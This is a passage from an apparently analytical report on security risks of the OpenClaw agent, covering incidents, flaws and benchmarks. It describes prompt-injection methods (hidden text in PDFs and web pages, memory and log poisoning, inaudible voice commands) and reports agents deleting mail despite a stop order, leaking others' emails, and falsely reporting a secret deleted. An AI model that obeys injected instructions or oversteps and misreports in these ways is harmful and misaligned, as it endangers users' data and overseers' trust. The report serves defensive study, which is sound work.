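The agent had understood the request correctly, so a clearer instruction wouldn't have helped. Blocking shell commands that come from a group chat would have prevented the leak. Running the agent under a separate account with an almost empty home folder would have made the list harmless. An approval prompt before posting might have worked too, if the approver had looked at the list.

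### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw on a Mac mini to archive old mail from some of her accounts. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she then asked it to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

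The agent started clearing the inbox. Willison describes screenshots in which Yue sent four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, first asking what the agent was doing and finally writing "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept executing commands, so Yue had to run to the Mac mini and kill the processes.

In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she explains that the same request had worked for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. She had also deleted every "be proactive" line she could find in the agent's instruction files, and hadn't worked out whether she had missed one. Wang and colleagues later produced the same kind of failure in their inbox test, which makes her explanation plausible, though it is still her own diagnosis.

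Fewer emails may have been permanently lost than the headlines suggest. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the agent described moving hundreds of emails to the trash and the archive. Archived emails still exist, and mail services usually keep trashed ones for some weeks.

A mail login without permission to delete would have stopped the agent from deleting emails, whatever the summary contained, and the agent could still have made suggestions. Code that blocked every delete command until Yue approved it would also have stopped it. A sandbox around the Mac mini's files would not have helped, because the emails were on a server and Yue had given the agent the login.

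Tom's Hardware reports two other suggestions from commenters. Yue could have put the rule in MEMORY.md, which OpenClaw keeps outside the conversation. Compaction would not have removed the rule from there, but it would still have worked only if the model followed it. She could also have sent the single word "stop", which OpenClaw's software handles without relying on the model. Built-in stop commands have had faults too. A June issue of the Openclaw Newsletter (2026) lists a fix for one that made `/stop` do nothing while a user-requested compaction was running. There is no evidence that this fault played a part in Yue's case.

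Afterwards the agent produced an apology and a promise that it wouldn't happen again. It also wrote the rule into its memory file, the only one of these steps that could affect a later session.

### Incidents without a count of ordinary use

These two cases show that such accidents happen, but they are almost no help in estimating how often. Calculating a rate also requires the number of uneventful sessions, which people rarely report. If 40,000 copies of OpenClaw each handled ten requests a day, and one request in a million ended in disaster, there would still be a new disaster to report every two or three days.

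Publicity also distorts the evidence. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue's post drew close to ten million views. Her job surely accounts for much of that attention. The article quotes a speaker at a Barcelona trade fair who said that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox", while Windows Central reported that it had deleted hundreds of emails. The entry for the case in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, is based on one news report.

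Some damage may also go unreported because nobody notices it. People notice an emptied inbox within minutes, but they may never notice a wrong total in a spreadsheet or a document sent to the wrong colleague.

Experiments record the number of trials, so they can give rates, but those rates apply only to the conditions tested. Wang and colleagues' rate of 30 in 100 comes from one open model in sessions long enough to force compaction, so it doesn't measure the risk of asking an agent to look at an inbox. Yue's weeks of success with a toy inbox couldn't reveal the risk from compaction, because the inbox was too small to trigger it.

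## Who can give the agent commands, by voice and by text

The tester who got Clawd to post a home folder to a group chat did it by sending the agent a message, without any special access to the computer.

Authentication establishes who gave a command, and authorization determines whether that person may order that particular action. If the operator's ten-year-old asks for the March invoices, correctly identifying the child doesn't settle whether the child should see them. Checking who sent a request also doesn't stop prompt injection, such as an order hidden in an invoice, because the operator really did ask the agent to read the invoices.

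### What a microphone can establish

In hands-free use, a wake-word detector listens continuously for a short phrase and then starts the speech recogniser. Neither program checks who is talking.

An agent that should obey only its operator's voice needs speaker verification, which builds a numerical profile of someone's voice from a few sample recordings and compares new speech with it. The program accepts the speaker if the similarity is above a threshold. A low threshold accepts more strangers, and a high one may reject an operator with a cold. Picovoice, a company that sells voice software, recommends combining a wake word with speaker verification, as Apple does in its personalised "Hey Siri".

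OpenClaw's *Voice wake (macOS)* describes a wake word and speech recognition, but no speaker verification. In the default mode, the detector is always on. It reacts only if the speaker pauses for 0.55 seconds after the wake word, which should filter out some ordinary conversation. After about two seconds of silence, the app sends the transcript to the agent without asking for confirmation, adding a line that identifies the computer but not the speaker. The transcript goes into the operator's active chat session or the gateway's main one, so anyone in the room who says the wake word can give the agent commands with the operator's authority.

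Voice-controlled agents can be activated by accident, without an attacker. In 2020, researchers in Bochum reported more than 1,000 phrases that wrongly woke commercial voice assistants. A smart speaker that wakes by mistake usually just replies that it didn't understand, but an agent with full control of a computer could treat a colleague's "just delete the whole folder" as a request. OpenClaw's app records for at most 120 seconds, which is long enough to capture a good deal of conversation. The Bochum researchers tested other companies' detectors, so their results don't show how often OpenClaw activates by mistake.

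The app also has a push-to-talk mode, in which the operator holds down a key while speaking. This prevents most accidental activations, and a bystander would have to reach the keyboard to give a command. After the operator releases the key, a short delay leaves time to edit the text.

Talk mode, OpenClaw's setting for spoken conversation, listens continuously and, on a Mac, sends what it has transcribed after a 0.7-second pause. A laptop microphone in a shared office does not separate one speaker from another. For Discord voice channels, however, OpenClaw's documentation page *Talk mode* specifies a separate connection for each speaker, and the agent's work stays linked to the person who asked for it.

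### Cloned voices and inaudible commands

Speaker verification could reject a voice on television, but it might accept a recording of the operator. A cloned voice is more useful to an attacker than a recording because it can say things the operator never said. Cloning no longer takes special equipment, since Talk mode can use a model running on the Mac to clone a voice for the agent's replies from one recording and its exact transcript. An attacker who had a recording of the operator could use similar software to imitate them. Whether the imitation would pass depends on the verifier, and OpenClaw's wake-word mode apparently doesn't have one.

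An attacker can also send commands that people in the room can't hear. In DolphinAttack, published in 2017, researchers at Zhejiang University moved spoken commands to frequencies above 20 kHz, beyond human hearing. Part of the output of a microphone's circuitry depends on the square of its input. If *m(t)* is the speech and *ω* the ultrasonic frequency, the attacker plays (1 + *m(t)*) cos(*ωt*). Squaring this produces several terms, including *m(t)* at its ordinary frequency, which the speech recogniser processes like any other speech. The attack worked on assistants such as Siri and Alexa from less than two metres away.

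Some newer models process sound directly instead of working from a transcript. An attacker can calculate small changes to a waveform that alter such a model's output, although a person hears only noise. In 2025, Sadasivan and colleagues used crafted noise to make Qwen2-Audio, an open speech-capable model, respond to a wake phrase and to a command about changing a calendar event. OpenClaw can also use models of this kind. But the experiment was on a model rather than a full-control agent, and DolphinAttack was on consumer voice assistants, so neither is evidence of a real attack on an agent like OpenClaw.

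### Calling the agent by telephone

The documented voice flaws in OpenClaw itself concern telephone calls. OpenClaw's guide *Voice call plugin* describes an optional add-on that lets the agent make and receive calls. Incoming calls are off by default. An operator who turns them on can list the permitted numbers, but the guide calls this a "low-assurance caller-ID screen". The plugin can verify that a notice of a call came from the telephone provider, but not that the caller owns the number shown, which can be faked. By default, calls from the same number share a conversation memory, so an impostor could ask about earlier calls.

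In early versions, the list of permitted numbers didn't work properly either. OSV's *CVE-2026-28446* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a check that accepted calls without a caller ID and matched only the end of a phone number. An unapproved caller could reach the agent and have it run tools. The entry rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity and lists version 2026.2.2 as the fix. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-28446* (2026), installations without the plugin were not affected.

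A second flaw, fixed in version 2026.2.3, let outsiders send the plugin fake notices of calls. Its entry in another database, GCVE (2026), includes a 9 March assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which recorded exploitation as "none". The OSV entry for the first flaw doesn't report a real attack either.

Along with better authentication, authorization can make calls safer by limiting what even a permitted caller can order. The plugin has a "safe-read-only" policy for live voice conversations, which lets the agent read files, search its memory and look things up on the web but not run shell commands. Under this policy, a caller with a faked number could still ask the agent to read private files aloud.

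### Pairing codes, allowlists and group chats

Text channels identify the sender better than a voice or caller ID does. A WhatsApp or Telegram message comes from a logged-in account, which the gateway can check before it passes the message to the model.

OpenClaw screens unknown senders through a pairing process. If an unknown account writes to the agent, the gateway replies with an eight-character code and holds the message until the operator approves the sender. According to ClawCentral, a code expires after an hour, and each channel allows three pending requests by default. The operator can also add permitted accounts to an allowlist in advance. To open the agent to everyone, the operator must deliberately change the policy and add a wildcard entry to the allowlist, according to OpenClaw's introductory documentation.

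Ordinary code performs these checks, so clever wording in a message can't get around them. But they verify the account rather than the person using it, so a message sent by someone who picks up the operator's unlocked phone will pass.

Group chats are harder to secure because everyone in the group can read and write messages. In *OpenClaw Security Hardening*, digitalknk recommends allowing only named groups and having the agent respond only to messages that mention it. This makes unintended replies less likely, but any member can still trigger the agent by mentioning it. digitalknk also advises keeping dangerous tools away from agents in group chats, since somebody will eventually paste untrusted content into the chat.

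OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the agent's authority to use them. By default, an agent running outside the sandbox can also read the sessions of every other agent on the same gateway, including other users' conversations. The document describes most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". It therefore tells operators to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and to assume throughout that someone can manipulate the model.

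In May 2026, the OpenClaw project assumed one trusted operator per gateway. By July, it also supported a team whose members trust each other, including in group chats. The project did not promise at either time to protect hostile users from one another. For that, it recommends separate gateways with separate logins, ideally under different operating-system accounts or on different computers.

### ClawJacked and connections from the same machine

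Until late February 2026, OpenClaw relaxed several checks for connections from its own computer. Such a connection probably comes from one of the operator's own programs, but it can also come from a web page, whose code runs in the browser on that computer and may have been written by a stranger.

Oasis Security's *Vulnerability chain in OpenClaw allows any website to silently take full control* (2026) describes a flaw, which the company named ClawJacked, in how OpenClaw's gateway trusted connections from the same machine. Browsers restrict many kinds of contact between a web page and other services, but they let web pages connect to the gateway. The gateway required a password, but its limit on repeated guesses didn't apply to connections from the same machine, and Oasis Security measured hundreds of guesses per second. After a correct guess, the gateway approved the page as a trusted device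 without asking the operator.

The attack as described depended on a password that was easy to guess, so the claim that "any website" could take control needs qualification. At 500 guesses per second, a script can try 10,000 common passwords in 20 seconds, but trying every combination of eight random lower-case letters would take about 13 years.

A successful attacker could read the gateway's settings and logs, list connected devices and give the agent orders, such as searching the operator's Slack messages for access keys. Oasis Security demonstrated the attack from a browser, with no visible sign of it on the page. The company sells software for managing agents' access, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but OpenClaw's developers also rated the flaw high severity.

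They released a fix within 24 hours. Oasis Security and The Hacker News (2026) give the fixed version as 2026.2.25, released on 26 February, while Techzine gives 2026.2.26. According to Techzine, the patch limits the trust given to local connections. Oasis Security's announcement doesn't mention any victims.

ClawJacked resembles Hardy's story of the compiler. The website couldn't reach the gateway from outside, but the operator's browser could reach it, and the gateway didn't distinguish between the browser and a page open in it.

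### Gateways open to the internet

An operator who wants to use the agent away from home may make its gateway reachable from other computers. If the settings are wrong, anyone on the internet can try to connect.

Estimates of how many gateways are exposed in this way vary widely. Tangermann, in *OpenClaw Bots Are a Security Disaster*, reported a count of more than 18,000 by the security firm Gen Threat Labs in March 2026. Xataka's retrospective said there were 42,000 at one point. *Your Agent, Their Asset*, an April 2026 safety study of OpenClaw, cites an article whose headline gave a figure of over 220,000.

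Security firms usually get such counts by sending requests to many internet addresses and looking for replies typical of the software. A scan can count one computer twice if its address changes, include decoys that researchers set up to observe attackers, and miss gateways that use unusual settings. The three figures come with too little detail about the method to tell whether the twelvefold difference reflects real growth or different ways of counting. They support an estimate of many thousands, but not a precise total.

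An exposed gateway may still require a password before it accepts commands, but attackers can try to guess the password or exploit a flaw. The Hacker News describes one such flaw that let outsiders write text into the log files of a publicly reachable gateway. The agent sometimes reads its logs to diagnose problems, so the text could influence what it did next. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.2.13, released on 14 February.

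### Twenty researchers and six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what people other than the operator could get OpenClaw agents to do. They set up six agents, each on its own virtual machine in the cloud, with storage, email and access to the chat service Discord. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks in February, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave in any way they could think of. The study looked for failures, so it can't show how often they would occur in normal use.

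Several researchers obtained information or actions to which they had no right:

- Mira and Doug, the two Claude agents, ran shell commands and transferred files for a researcher who wasn't their operator. They did most of what she asked if it didn't look harmful.
- A researcher complained to Ash, a Kimi agent, about a lost email, claimed to be short of time and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash supplied 124 records with senders and subjects, mostly unrelated to the researcher, and later the full text of nine unrelated emails.
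- Jarvis, another Kimi agent, managed a mailbox containing a fictional man's social security number and bank details. It refused a direct request for the number, but it disclosed everything when someone asked for the whole email.
- Ash agreed to delete an email containing a secret but had no tool for deleting emails. After the researcher approved a more drastic option, it wiped its own mail set-up and reported the secret deleted. The email was still on the provider's server.

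In the clearest authentication failure, a researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's operator. In a channel where the researcher and Ash had already talked, Ash compared the account's permanent ID with the earlier one and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the name. On the researcher's orders, it deleted its memory and instruction files, changed its own name and reassigned administrative access.

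In both channels, the protection depended on whether the model compared the IDs. A gateway allowlist would have compared them every time, before the model received anything. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the operator's permanent ID to the agent's instructions. This would help, but the model would still be responsible for the comparison.

The agents did resist some attacks. Shapira's summary lists ten vulnerabilities and six "safety behaviors", though the second count is a little generous, since one entry is about Doug teaching Mira to download research papers. Ash rejected more than 14 attempts to give it disguised instructions. Doug and Mira rejected an email from someone posing as their operator, although their check was circular.

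### Steinberger's reply

In his OpenClaw post on security, which uses figures from 30 April, Steinberger objected to the way the study presented its results. He wrote that the researchers had run OpenClaw "in sudo mode with disabled guardrails, broad shell access and no sandboxing", as if users got this by default. ("Sudo" is a command that runs programs with administrator rights.) The paper supports part of his complaint:

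| Steinberger's claim | What the paper reports |
|---|---|
| The agents had administrator rights | Only some of them did |
| The researchers had disabled guardrails and allowed broad shell access | Correct: the agents had unrestricted shell access and no limits on their tools |
| There was no sandboxing | Each agent ran in an isolated virtual machine, but the researchers didn't restrict its tools inside it |
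| The paper presented this as the standard set-up | The first version disclosed the shell access without explaining that it differed from the defaults; the revised version does explain this |

The virtual machines protected the researchers' personal computers but not the emails, because the agents needed access to the mailboxes to do their work. "No sandboxing" is therefore wrong about the computers, but it fairly describes how freely the agents could act on what they had access to.

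A recent default installation of OpenClaw also resembles the study's set-up more than the reply suggests. OpenClaw's own sandbox is off unless the operator turns it on. By September 2026, the project's documentation also stated that shell commands on the host run without approval prompts by default, which the developers describe as an intentional choice for a single trusted operator. That default may have been different in February, so the documentation doesn't prove the revised paper wrong about the settings at the time.

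Steinberger's broader objection, that he designed OpenClaw for one trusted person per agent, is more convincing. Sharing an agent with untrusted people also gives them its access to tools. He recommends that groups and companies turn on sandboxing and use separate agents and logins for people with different levels of trust. The revised paper acknowledges that its set-up went against OpenClaw's security advice by giving untrusted people direct access to the agents on Discord. An allowlist containing only the operator's account would have blocked the false Chris and the Discord requests for other people's emails.

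Restricting who could use Discord would not have restricted email in the same way. An operator can keep everyone else off Discord and still ask the agent to read and answer a mailbox, where anyone who knows the address can write to it. One researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira to ask them to remember their conversations, and both created files that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten messages with attachments of about 10 MB each, and the mail server stopped working after the tenth.

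## Prompt injection from web pages and other content

An agent may read web pages and emails, which anyone can write. Most of this text is harmless. Prompt injection happens when the model treats some of it as an instruction, even though it didn't come from the operator. These instructions can also reach the model in images or sound recordings.

### Jailbreaks, databases and one long sequence

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, naming it after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that many people now confuse it with jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to trick a model into producing something its developer has forbidden, such as a recipe for napalm. In prompt injection, someone else attacks the user, who may only have asked for a summary. Developers who confuse the two may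 dismiss prompt injection because they think it only leads to embarrassing answers.

SQL is a language for querying databases. Suppose a website builds a query by pasting a customer's name into an SQL command. An attacker can type part of a command into the name field, and the database will run it. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the name separate, so the database never runs the name as a command.

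In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison between the two attacks dangerous because a language model has no separate slot for data. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one run of tokens, and all it does with them is predict the next token.

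Agents use markers to show where the operator's message ends and a tool's result begins, and developers train models to give the operator's words more weight. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the rest of the prompt. Nothing outside the model stops it from following an instruction in a tool result, as an operating system would stop a program from opening another user's file.

David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", unlike a classical confused deputy such as Hardy's compiler, which can be fixed. He advises designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can call, and to ask what the worst result would be. If the agent has full control of a computer, the attacker could do roughly what anyone with access to the operator's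 unlocked laptop could do.

### A fifth email

In the invoice example, the agent found four messages. Suppose there is a fifth, from a stranger, with "March invoice" in the subject line and a PDF attached. The PDF looks like an ordinary bill, but it contains a paragraph in tiny, pale type that presents an extra step as a normal part of processing the invoice.

The agent's search returns the message because it matches the request. The agent saves the attachment and extracts its text, which makes the pale type as legible as the rest. The model may ignore the paragraph or warn the operator about it. Or it may produce a tool call that carries out the extra step, such as a command that sends a file of access keys to an outside address.

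The call passes the schema check because it is correctly formed, and the operating system allows it because the account may read that file and use the network. The agent then adds up the invoices, and the laptop reads out the correct totals. The attacker needed only an email address and a guess that somebody's agent would look for invoices.

Security researchers have demonstrated this sort of chain on real products. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes an attack that the firm PromptArmor demonstrated on Google's Antigravity, a programming tool. PromptArmor hid instructions in one-pixel type on a web page that looked like a technical guide. Google's Gemini model read the page, collected login details and code from the user's workspace, and leaked them by opening a malicious site in a browser.

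### The lethal trifecta

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". People tend to underestimate the third part. Any web request can carry data out, even one that only loads an image, and so can a link that the user clicks.

In June 2025 he listed recent cases in Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub's official connector for AI tools and GitLab's Duo chatbot. The companies usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route the model could use to send data out, though it could still follow a hidden instruction. That protects people who use a finished product, but not those who combine tools themselves, as an OpenClaw operator does by connecting a mailbox, a browser and a chat account to one agent.

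An agent with full control of somebody's everyday computer has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outward, unless the operator restricts it with a limit outside the model. An operator can keep private data away by running the agent on a spare computer with an empty account, but the agent becomes useful for personal tasks only as the operator gives it mail and files. Untrusted content is harder to avoid because, even without email or the web, the Documents folder contains files that other people wrote. The shell also lets the agent contact any address the laptop can reach. An operator with a local model could disconnect the laptop from the network, but then the agent couldn't fetch the invoices.

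Willison presents the trifecta as a rule about data theft, but an attacker can destroy data without meeting all of its conditions. To delete the Documents folder, the attacker only has to get an instruction to a model that can delete files, and doesn't need to know what the folder contains or receive a reply. Disconnecting the network after the agent has read a hostile PDF would protect the access keys, but the files would still be at risk.

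### From a forum post to the operating system

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones et al., 2025) tested whether text on a website could make an agent damage the computer it was running on. The researchers connected a virtual machine running Ubuntu to copies of three web services: a file-sharing site, a forum like Reddit and a workplace chat program like Slack. The attacker could write only where an ordinary user could, such as in a forum comment, and could not change the user's request or the agent's software.

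The researchers combined nine harmless requests, such as installing a program by following advice on the forum, with 24 harmful goals. They phrased each request either vaguely or precisely and wrote each attack either in plain language or as code, for a total of 864 cases (9 × 24 × 2 × 2). The goals target the three standard properties of computer security: confidentiality (copying files out), integrity (altering or deleting data) and availability (stopping the machine or its services from working).

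Each test started on the page with the hostile text, so an agent couldn't pass by failing to reach it. The researchers measured the attack success rate with a script that checked whether the attack had achieved its goal. For the attempt rate, they used a language model to classify, from the record of each run, whether the agent had tried to carry out the attack. They ran every case three times and counted the attack as successful if it succeeded in any run.

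| Agent | Attempted the attack | Completed it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% |
| OpenAI's Operator, with a user who approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Operator, with an attentive user | 14.1% | 7.6% |

The gap between attempted and completed attacks comes mostly from the agents' incompetence. An agent that tries to send a private file to a stranger and fails halfway has not resisted the attack. The gap was widest for confidentiality attacks, in which the agent had to find a file, extract its contents and post them somewhere. No agent completed one through the file-sharing site or the forum, though GPT-4o attempted 73 and 88 per cent of them respectively. GPT-4o completed over 90 per cent of the integrity attacks on all three sites, because deleting something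 takes only one command. In these tests, the attacks that needed no outward communication worked best.

Operator's low score depends on how its user responds. The program asks for confirmation before critical actions and warns of suspected injections, and Liao and colleagues assumed that the user would then stop the attack. With a user who always agreed, the attack success rate was four times as high.

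More capable agents are also more likely to complete the attacks they attempt. The researchers took 50 of the most successful cases and required agents to find the hostile page themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 25 of the 50 attacks, but it failed to reach the page in 15 cases and failed to finish the attack in seven. Claude Opus 4.5 rarely had either problem, and attackers succeeded in 38 of 46 cases, or 83 per cent. Its successor, Opus 4.6, recognised the injection in 25 cases and carried out the attack in the other 25. Because the researchers had selected these cases for their success, the 50 per cent rate does not apply to an average hostile page. But the attacks that failed against Opus 4.6 did so because it recognised the injection, rather than because it was unable to complete them.

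### Instructions that anyone could see

The hostile text doesn't have to be hidden, because often nobody is watching the screen. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 cases in which the instruction appears openly on the page. It came in a pop-up on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, and as a message on imitations of Messenger and an email service. The attacker knew nothing about the user's request or the agent's design. More than half the cases combined a leak of private information with an unauthorized change, such as uploading a file and then deleting it.

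The study tested two Claude models with full access to a computer and six models that could only use a browser. A panel of three language models judged by majority vote whether the agent had attempted the attack and whether it had completed it. On a sample that people had labelled, the panel was right 98 per cent of the time about attempts and 95 per cent about completions.

With full access to a computer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 59.4 per cent of the attacks on Booking.com and completed 36.7 per cent. On email, it attempted 38.5 per cent and completed 37.2 per cent, so nearly every attempt succeeded. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed none of the attacks on BBC News but 51.3 per cent of those on Messenger, the highest rate for either Claude model. GPT-5, using only a browser, attempted every attack on the three sites with pop-ups and completed between 84 and 97 per cent of them.

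Cao and colleagues conclude that Anthropic's built-in defences gave the computer-use agents some protection that the browser agents lacked. The evidence for this is mixed. The two groups faced different cases, and on Messenger, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the injected task more often when it controlled the whole computer (46.2 per cent) than when it controlled only the browser (16.7 per cent). However, Messenger supplied only about 23 of the 306 cases.

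The user's request strongly affected how often the model attempted an attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 97 per cent of the attacks when the researchers asked it to reply to emails, and 17 per cent when they asked it to summarise them. Sending a message fits a request to reply, so a hostile instruction to send one looks like part of the task. By the same logic, a hostile instruction about checking an invoice is probably more likely to work during the invoice task than one about the operator's photographs.

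### What newer models do

Nearly all the models in these two studies are out of date. The best recent figures come from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a new model. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports results on a prompt injection benchmark. It built the benchmark with the security firm Gray Swan, the British government's AI Security Institute, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and other AI developers. Participants in a competition looked for attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, computer use and tool use. The benchmark uses 1,130 of their attacks, chosen because they worked on several models.

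A single attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2 per cent of cases, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0 per cent. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the figures were 3.1 and 20.0 per cent. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 30.4 per cent of cases against GPT-5.6 Terra, 43.9 per cent against GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.5 per cent against Meta's Muse Spark. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on this benchmark in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September.

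Opus 5's rates are lower than most of those in the two studies. The improvement is probably real, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Anthropic supplied both its own and its competitors' figures, and little published data exists to check them against. VentureBeat compared what the big developers had published by spring 2026 and found only one injection score in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which covered known attacks on its connectors to other services. Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3.

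One model's results can also vary widely with the kind of work. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's Mythos 5 ranked second to Opus 5 in the July benchmark, but in a separate browser test 29.7 per cent of attacks on it succeeded when Anthropic switched off the extra safeguards. An OpenClaw operator who relies on only one of these results could choose a model that is vulnerable in the work it will do.

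### Training, filters and attackers who adapt

Developers defend against prompt injection by training the model to prefer the operator's instructions to anything in a tool result. They also mark outside text as data, a technique Microsoft calls spotlighting, and use separate programs, often small language models, to check incoming text for signs of an attack. David C regards all three defenses as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the technology doesn't have. He expects them to make attacks harder, but warns buyers about any product whose makers claim to "stop" prompt injection. He is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase.

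RedTeamCUA tested two filters, LlamaFirewall and the detection method PromptArmor, on its 50 hardest cases, and the best version detected only 30 per cent of the injections. Meta SecAlign, an open model trained to put trusted instructions first, still followed the attacker's instructions in about half the cases. Telling the agent in its standing instructions to watch for injections left attack success rates near 50 per cent. In VPI-Bench, a similar warning helped on some sites and hurt on others.

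Testing against a fixed set of attacks also makes a defence look stronger than it is, because real attackers change their approach when it fails. In *The attacker moves second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had found attack success rates near zero.

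Anthropic now runs adaptive tests of its own. It tests coding and computer use with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that refines its attacks by trial and error, and browsing with attacks by professional testers. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with the model's extended thinking on, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Kind of work | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no extra safeguards | Opus 5, no extra safeguards | Opus 5 with safeguards |
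|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

The safeguards in the first two rows are filters that inspect each tool result before the model acts on it. In the browser row, Anthropic also used a second program that blocks dangerous tool calls, a combination it calls auto mode. Filters can be worth having. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, improved safeguards cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0 to 1.4 per cent, compared with 7.6 per cent for the previous version.

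Based on the zero in the last row, The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which overstates the result. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible ones, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2 per cent, and each attacker had only ten attempts. The article also cites OpenAI's admission in December that developers may never fully solve the problem.

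The last column may not apply to OpenClaw, because Anthropic describes these safeguards as features of its own products, such as Claude Cowork. An operator who connects OpenClaw to Opus 5 probably doesn't get them, so the column without extra safeguards is the better guide. An operator who uses a small local model to save money may get much less protection than Opus 5 provides on its own.

Anthropic says its adaptive tests deliberately favour the attacker, since real attackers don't know the target's set-up and risk detection if they keep trying. This is less reassuring for an open-source agent, because an attacker can install OpenClaw, connect it to a popular model and practise for weeks on a private copy without any victim noticing. The attacker still has to guess the operator's request and tools, but a request involving invoices is easy to guess. The coding test may also understate the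 danger, because Shade had developed its attacks on older models before Anthropic used them on Opus 5.

### Instructions that wait in memory and logs

An agent with lasting memory can also save hostile text, or its own summary of it, and act on it in a later session. Suppose the fifth invoice contains a sentence saying that a regular supplier has changed banks, and the agent records the new account number in MEMORY.md. Three weeks later, the operator asks the agent to pay the supplier, and the model reads the number in its own notes, with no sign that it came from a stranger.

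Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) adds persistent memory as a fourth part to Willison's three. The company, which sells security products, argues that an attacker could split an instruction into harmless-looking fragments that the agent stores at different times and later combines. It says that OpenClaw stored web text, the operator's commands and the output of skills in the same way, without recording how much to trust each. The article establishes that this route exists, but it contains no experiment to show how often such an attack would work.

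Memory also weakens the precaution of letting the agent read strangers' emails only in sessions where it can't access the network or delete anything. If these restricted sessions share memory files with unrestricted ones, a note saved in a restricted session will turn up in the prompt of an unrestricted one. Cleaning up is also awkward, since Li and colleagues found that deleting a memory file left a copy of its text in the session record.

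The flaw that let outsiders write into the logs of exposed gateways showed that injected text can also reach an agent through log files. Eye Security, quoted by The Hacker News, said the impact would not be "instant takeover". It said the model would first have to mistake the text for genuine operational information, and might then reveal data or misuse a connected service. Even with that flaw closed, logs can contain untrusted text. For instance, an error message can quote the web page that caused the error, and the agent will read the quotation along with the rest.

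### Two hundred hostile pages

Even an attack with a low success rate can pose a high risk when repeated. If each hostile page succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* pages succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 1 per cent success rate, this chance passes 50 per cent at the 69th page and reaches about 87 per cent after 200. At 0.2 per cent, the single-attempt rate for Opus 5 in July, it is still 33 per cent after 200 pages.

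A 1 per cent success rate for prompt injection attacks is a realistic starting estimate. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that rate from a test against an adaptive attacker and describes it as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem. Willison similarly argues that filters that catch 95 per cent of attacks would get a failing grade in web security.

However, all 200 pages are hostile, while most pages are not. If one page in a thousand were hostile, an agent reading 100 pages a day would take about five and a half years to read 200 hostile ones. Nobody knows the true proportion, and it must differ a great deal between an agent that reads one company's internal documents and an agent that answers email sent to a public address.

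The published tests show that independence is also a poor assumption. The table compares the formula's predictions with the observed results of repeated attacks. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
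| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
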